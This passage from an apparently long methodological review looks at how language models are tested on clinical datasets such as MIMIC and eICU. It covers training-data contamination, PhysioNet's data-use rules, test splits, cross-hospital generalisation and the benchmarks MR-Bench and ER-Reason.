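They then asked models 100 questions about such abbreviations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96% right and was the only general-purpose model tested that interpreted AVSS correctly. Anthropic hasn't published the model's training data, so outsiders can't tell how it got this right. It may have been trained on MIMIC notes or on other medical text that Dolma lacks, or it may have inferred the meaning from the question.

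Me-LLaMA is a clearer case, because its developers say they trained it on MIMIC notes. It scored 84%, compared with 61% for Llama 2, the model it was built from. Some of that gain probably came from training on medical text in general. Meditron 8B, whose developers used medical papers and guidelines, also outscored its base model, by 62% to 49%.

None of this shows that a model memorised particular patients. Researchers can test for that by giving a model the start of a note and checking whether it continues the note word for word. But hospital notes contain a lot of template wording, so a match may only show that the model has seen similar notes. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) warns that models trained on health records may expose private information even if the records were de-identified.

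When developers publish the training data, researchers can search it. Jia and colleagues looked for ten sentences from another collection of clinical notes in two open text collections and found none. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can do this for those companies' main models. Failing to make a model recite a note doesn't rule out that it saw the note in training, because it could have learned from the note without being able to repeat it. A model with a high MIMIC score may therefore have seen the data in training, but the score isn't evidence that it did.

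### PhysioNet's rules for language models

PhysioNet's data licence forbids users from sharing access with anyone else. PhysioNet applied this rule to language models in *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), which barred users from sending the data to ChatGPT or through OpenAI's API. It suggested using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service instead, provided that researchers opted out of human review.

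In its current rule, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), PhysioNet strongly advises researchers to run models on their own computers. If they use a cloud service, they must make sure that the provider doesn't store the data, train on it or let its staff read it. If they can't verify this, they shouldn't use the service. PhysioNet doesn't recommend any service or check providers itself.

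The 2025 notice is somewhat contradictory. It repeats that the agreement prohibits sending the data through APIs, then gives conditions for doing so. Researchers have taken the conditions as permission. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) processed MIMIC-III notes with Claude through Amazon Bedrock and with Gemini through Google's Vertex AI, on the grounds that neither service kept the data or trained on it.

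These rules have limited which models get tested. Hager and colleagues couldn't send their cases to GPT-4, so the low diagnostic scores they published in 2024 came from versions of Llama 2. Many leading models are now available through cloud services with suitable terms, but a model offered only through a consumer app still can't be tested on MIMIC.

The rules also make results harder to repeat. PhysioNet treats anything derived from MIMIC, including models, as sensitive and asks researchers to share it only on PhysioNet under the original agreement (*Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC*, 2024). This keeps test questions off the open web, so models are less likely to have seen them before. But anyone who wants to repeat a test first needs approval, and in June 2026 PhysioNet warned of significant delays because of staffing changes (*2026 News*, 2026).

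Readers without access to the data can't inspect a model's mistakes. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) compared 50 pairs of written explanations but published only the totals, because the examples contained sensitive text. The data use agreement requires researchers who publish results to share their code. That may not be enough to reproduce a test when a language model wrote the questions, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did for Turtel and colleagues, because rerunning the code can produce different questions.

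### The withheld patients

MIMIC's makers have held back a group of patients who could help measure a model's prior exposure to the data. In v2.1, released in November 2022, they removed 15,748 people from MIMIC-IV, about 5% of the total, to use as an internal test set. These people had 23,093 hospital admissions and 3,762 ICU stays. Two months later, v2.2 changed which patients were in the set.

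Johnson and colleagues don't explain the change or give the number of patients affected. The totals for v2.2 are lower than those for v2.0 by 15,748 patients, 23,093 admissions and 3,762 ICU stays, the same numbers as for v2.1. Two sets of different people are unlikely to match on all three counts, so the makers may have copied one set of figures from the other.

The withheld patients' structured data were in v2.0, and anyone who downloaded that version may still have the data. Their discharge summaries are probably less exposed, because the makers released MIMIC-IV's notes in January 2023, after they had started to withhold patients. But patients who were in the ICU before 2013 may also be in MIMIC-III, along with their notes. The best test of prior exposure would therefore use discharge summaries of withheld patients who first came to the hospital after 2012.

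Suppose a model answered 80% of questions correctly for a large random sample of public patients and 72% for a similar sample of withheld ones. Both groups come from the same hospital and years, so the most likely explanation would be that the model had already seen the public patients' records. Johnson and colleagues do not describe using the withheld patients this way, or any way for outside teams to have a model scored on them. PhysioNet already scores outside teams' programs in an annual challenge, which in 2026 is about sleep studies.

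### No official split

MIMIC's makers don't divide the public patients into training and test sets, so each team makes its own split. Turtel and colleagues, for example, wrote 6,900 yes-or-no questions about what would happen next in 702 MIMIC-III admissions. They trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on 6,400 of them and tested it on the other 500, which came from different patients. The model's AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.799, slightly above GPT-5's 0.795. The lead over GPT-5 means little because, at about ten questions per admission, the 500 test questions cover only about 50 admissions.

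The paper also reports choosing the final version of the model by its performance on validation data, but the published split has only training and test questions. If the researchers used the test questions to choose that version, the score is a little too high.

Separate splits cause more trouble when researchers reuse each other's models. Suppose one team publishes a model trained on a random 80% of MIMIC-IV's patients. If a second team tests it on 100 randomly chosen patients from the same dataset, about 80 of them will have been in the training data. The second team can avoid this only if the first published the IDs of the patients it used for training. A shared convention, such as reserving every patient whose ID ends in 7 for testing, would easily prevent the problem.

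### One hospital, however many patients

Even a model with no prior exposure may do worse at other hospitals. Suppose the invented woman with septic shock arrives at a hospital whose standard first antibiotic differs from the one in Boston. A model tuned on MIMIC may recommend the Boston drug, even though the local one works better against the bacteria in that area.

Adding more Boston patients to a test doesn't show how much this matters. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of a model's true accuracy between hospitals, and *σ* the standard deviation of individual results within a hospital. If a test has *H* hospitals with *n* patients each, the standard error of its estimate for hospitals in general is:

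standard error = √(*τ*²/*H* + *σ*²/(*H* × *n*))

Suppose a model is right about 70% of the time, so *σ* is about 46 percentage points, and its accuracy varies between hospitals by 5 points.

| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 patients from 1 hospital | 5.2 points |
| 100,000 patients from 1 hospital | 5.0 points |
| 40 patients from each of 25 hospitals | 1.8 points |

A paper on the first test would normally report an error of 1.4 points, because it would count only the variation between patients. Researchers can use eICU to measure the variation between hospitals as well, if they leave out hospitals that sent too little data.

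### From MIMIC to eICU

The most direct check is to train a model on one dataset and test it on the other. Researchers often do this with conventional risk models, but there are few results for language models, and the tests described in the previous sections don't reliably show how much scores drop from one dataset to the other.

Any drop in score from MIMIC-IV to eICU also needs to be compared with the drop for a model trained on both, because death is harder to predict in eICU. The language model that Chung and colleagues trained on records from both datasets had an AUROC of 0.813 on MIMIC-IV and 0.725 on eICU, a drop of 0.088. If a model trained only on MIMIC-IV scored 0.813 there and 0.690 on eICU, it would have lost 0.123, but 0.088 of that would be due to the harder task. Only the remaining 0.035 would be due to the move to new hospitals.

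The model's risk estimates may also be wrong even if it ranks patients well. In MIMIC-IV v2.2, 11.6% of ICU patients died in the hospital, compared with 9.0% in eICU. If the model can't tell from the data why eICU patients are less likely to die, its estimates will be too high. A standard correction multiplies the odds of death by the ratio of the two datasets' odds:

(0.090/0.910) / (0.116/0.884) = 0.75

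A patient with a 20% risk has odds of 0.25. The correction lowers the odds to 0.19, a risk of about 16%, without changing the AUROC.

Differences in record-keeping can also lower a model's score. A missing lactate result in MIMIC may mean the doctors chose not to order the test, but in eICU the hospital may not have sent the result. A model tuned on MIMIC's notes can't be tested properly on eICU because eICU lacks the free text needed.

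### Changes since the records were made

In February 2016, after the last eICU patients had left the hospital, an international task force changed the definition of sepsis. The old definition required only an infection with signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat, while the new one requires failing organs. If staff recorded "sepsis" for an eICU patient who had pneumonia and a fever but healthy organs, a model that follows the new definition could lose a point for leaving sepsis out.

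eICU also has no patients with Covid-19. MIMIC-IV has them, but its notes stop in 2019. Since then, many hospitals have introduced software that drafts notes from a recording of the visit. A test on MIMIC can't show how well a model reads a note that another language model wrote.

The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* introduced MR-Bench to test whether models cope with such changes. The benchmark uses 250 MIMIC-IV admissions from each of four periods. In one task, the model gets the patient's diagnoses, procedures, history and part of the drug list, and picks the missing drugs from eight options. Some wrong options interact dangerously with the right one. In the other, it picks the procedures the patient had.

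| Model | Drugs | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.4% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.0% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.4% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% | 60.2% |

The survey's main results combine the four periods, so they don't show whether any model did worse on older or newer patients. Separate scores would be easy to report, but with 250 admissions per period, a difference of less than about nine points could be due to chance. The survey also describes the test as covering "decades", but MIMIC-IV spans 15 years at most.

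The periods may be imprecise. If the researchers assigned all of a patient's admissions to that patient's anchor year group, they placed some later admissions in too early a period.

MR-Bench also has the usual weaknesses of taking answers from patient records. The diagnoses in the prompt are billing codes, and the drugs counted as correct are the ones the doctors prescribed. The survey says the patient histories come from progress notes, but MIMIC-IV has none, so they must come from discharge summaries.

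Tuning a model for medicine can improve its exam scores but make it worse on tasks built from hospital records. MedGemma-4B, a small model that Google adapted for medicine, averaged 51.6% on eight medical question sets, compared with 44.0% for the general model it came from. On MR-Bench, which is built from hospital records, MedGemma-4B scored 26.9% and the general model scored 37.1%.

### Patients and care that are thinly represented

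MIMIC-IV includes only people who came to the emergency department or an ICU at least once. It leaves out anyone who had a planned operation, a normal birth or months of cancer treatment but never went to either. It also has no children. MIMIC-III has newborns, but testing a model on them doesn't test how well it handles older children, such as a five-year-old with asthma.

About 77% of eICU's patients are recorded as white and 11% as Black. For ICU patients in an earlier version of MIMIC-IV, the figures are 66% and 9%, with other or unknown groups making up most of the rest. In a dataset this large, 9% is several thousand people, enough to check a risk model on Black patients. But the tests that rely on physicians' judgement are small. RealICU has 94 patients, and a random sample of that size would include about eight Black patients. If a model did badly on three of them, nobody could tell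 whether this was bias or chance.

Counting diagnosis codes overstates how much mental health care MIMIC-III covers. Zhang and colleagues found 14,882 MIMIC-III admissions with a discharge summary and at least one code from the chapter on mental disorders. That chapter includes tobacco and alcohol problems, and an admission with any of its codes counted even if the patient came for a heart operation. Of the 52 summaries in their sample, 23 were from medical or surgical admissions. MIMIC-III can show what happened after an overdose, but it contains little about the months of treatment before it.

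### ER-Reason

*ER-REASON* (Mehandru, Zack and colleagues, 2025), the emergency-note test, includes recent notes of many kinds and physicians' written reasons, both of which MIMIC-IV lacks. It contains 25,174 notes from 3,984 emergency visits by 3,437 patients at a large American teaching hospital between March 2022 and March 2024. (The abstract gives 3,984 as the number of patients.) For admitted patients, the notes include those from their previous hospital visit.

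The researchers also had emergency physicians write 72 rationales. A program took the physicians through each case in stages, and they explained which diseases they wanted to rule out, which findings and tests mattered, and how they would treat the patient. These rationales suit a test of reasoning better than a discharge summary does, because they include the diagnoses that turned out to be wrong.

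To score a model, a program turns both texts into lists of standard medical concepts and calculates:

concept recall = concepts in both texts / concepts in the physician's text

The measure doesn't penalise extra suggestions. Suppose a physician names 8 concepts. A model that names 10, including 4 of the physician's, scores 50%. A model that names 40, including 6 of the physician's, scores 75%, although a doctor might find its answer useless.

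OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the four models tested, with 42% for diseases to rule out, 55% for findings and tests, and 45% for treatment. GPT-4o got 39% for diseases to rule out, but an emergency physician who read 20 of its rationales rated that part 4 out of 5 for usefulness on average. Low overlap with one physician's text doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning, though one reader and 20 cases are weak evidence that the reasoning was good.

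The other tasks use recorded decisions, and simple rules do nearly as well as the models. The model o3-mini correctly judged how urgently a patient needed care 62.7% of the time, while always answering "urgent" would be right 54.8% of the time. It correctly predicted where the patient went next 63.1% of the time. It predicted that about 15% of patients would go home, when 37% did. If nearly all the others were admitted, always answering "admit" would do about as well.

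Scores for the final diagnosis depend heavily on how exact the answer has to be. Llama 3.2, a very small model, matched the billing code in 2.7% of cases but the broader category in 73.4%. This gap suggests that the categories are too broad to show much. Many emergency diagnoses may belong to no category, in which case two unrelated diagnoses could count as a match.

Mehandru and colleagues criticise MIMIC and eICU for having little free text, missing annotations and inconsistent links between a patient's records. The criticism about free text fits eICU and, to some extent, MIMIC-IV, but not MIMIC-III, which has two million notes. The criticism about links is fair for eICU's separate admissions but overstated for MIMIC. Like MIMIC, ER-Reason covers a single hospital. It also lacks the hourly bedside data that an ICU produces and leaves out how many beds were free, which affects who gets admitted.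 Its 72 rationales are too few to compare models on particular diseases.

### ICU databases from other hospitals and countries

Stanford's EHRSHOT, INSPECT and MedAlign contain longer patient histories from a second American hospital system. Researchers can also use two European intensive-care databases, AmsterdamUMCdb and HiRID. The CLIF consortium has converted the records of several American hospitals to a common format.

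| Source | Place and years | Size | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmsterdamUMCdb | Amsterdam, 2003–2016 | 20,109 patients | Sicker patients and more intensive treatment | Medical history, clinical notes |
| HiRID | Bern, 2005–2016 | 33,905 admissions | Monitor readings every two minutes | Medical history, clinical notes, links between admissions |
| CLIF | 19 American hospitals, 2020–2021 | Up to 185,241 ICU admissions, including MIMIC-IV's | Several hospitals during the pandemic | Open access to patient records |

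The two European databases are most useful for testing how well a model estimates risk and reads trends. HiRID has about 32 heart rate readings an hour, compared with about one in MIMIC-IV, so it can show whether a model detects a change that takes ten minutes. Neither database can test whether a model's reasons resemble a doctor's. Both end in 2016, so they can test a model in a different place but not on recent care. Like MIMIC and eICU, they come from wealthy countries, so a model that does well on all four could still fail in a hospital that can't measure lactate.

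CLIF is the strongest of the three on both place and time. *The epidemiology of ICU readmissions across ten health systems* (Amagai, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) used it with MIMIC-IV to study patients who returned to the ICU, excluding returns after a planned procedure. Of the patients who left an ICU, 8.6% came back during the same hospital stay, and 20.6% of those died in the hospital, compared with 2.1% of the others.

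A test builder could have a model predict, on the day a patient leaves the ICU, whether the patient will return within 72 hours, and compare the model's scores across the 19 hospitals. Patients returned within that time in 4.5% of cases. The hospitals generally keep their own records and share only results, so the model would have to run inside each hospital. This would also keep the patients' records out of the next model's training data.
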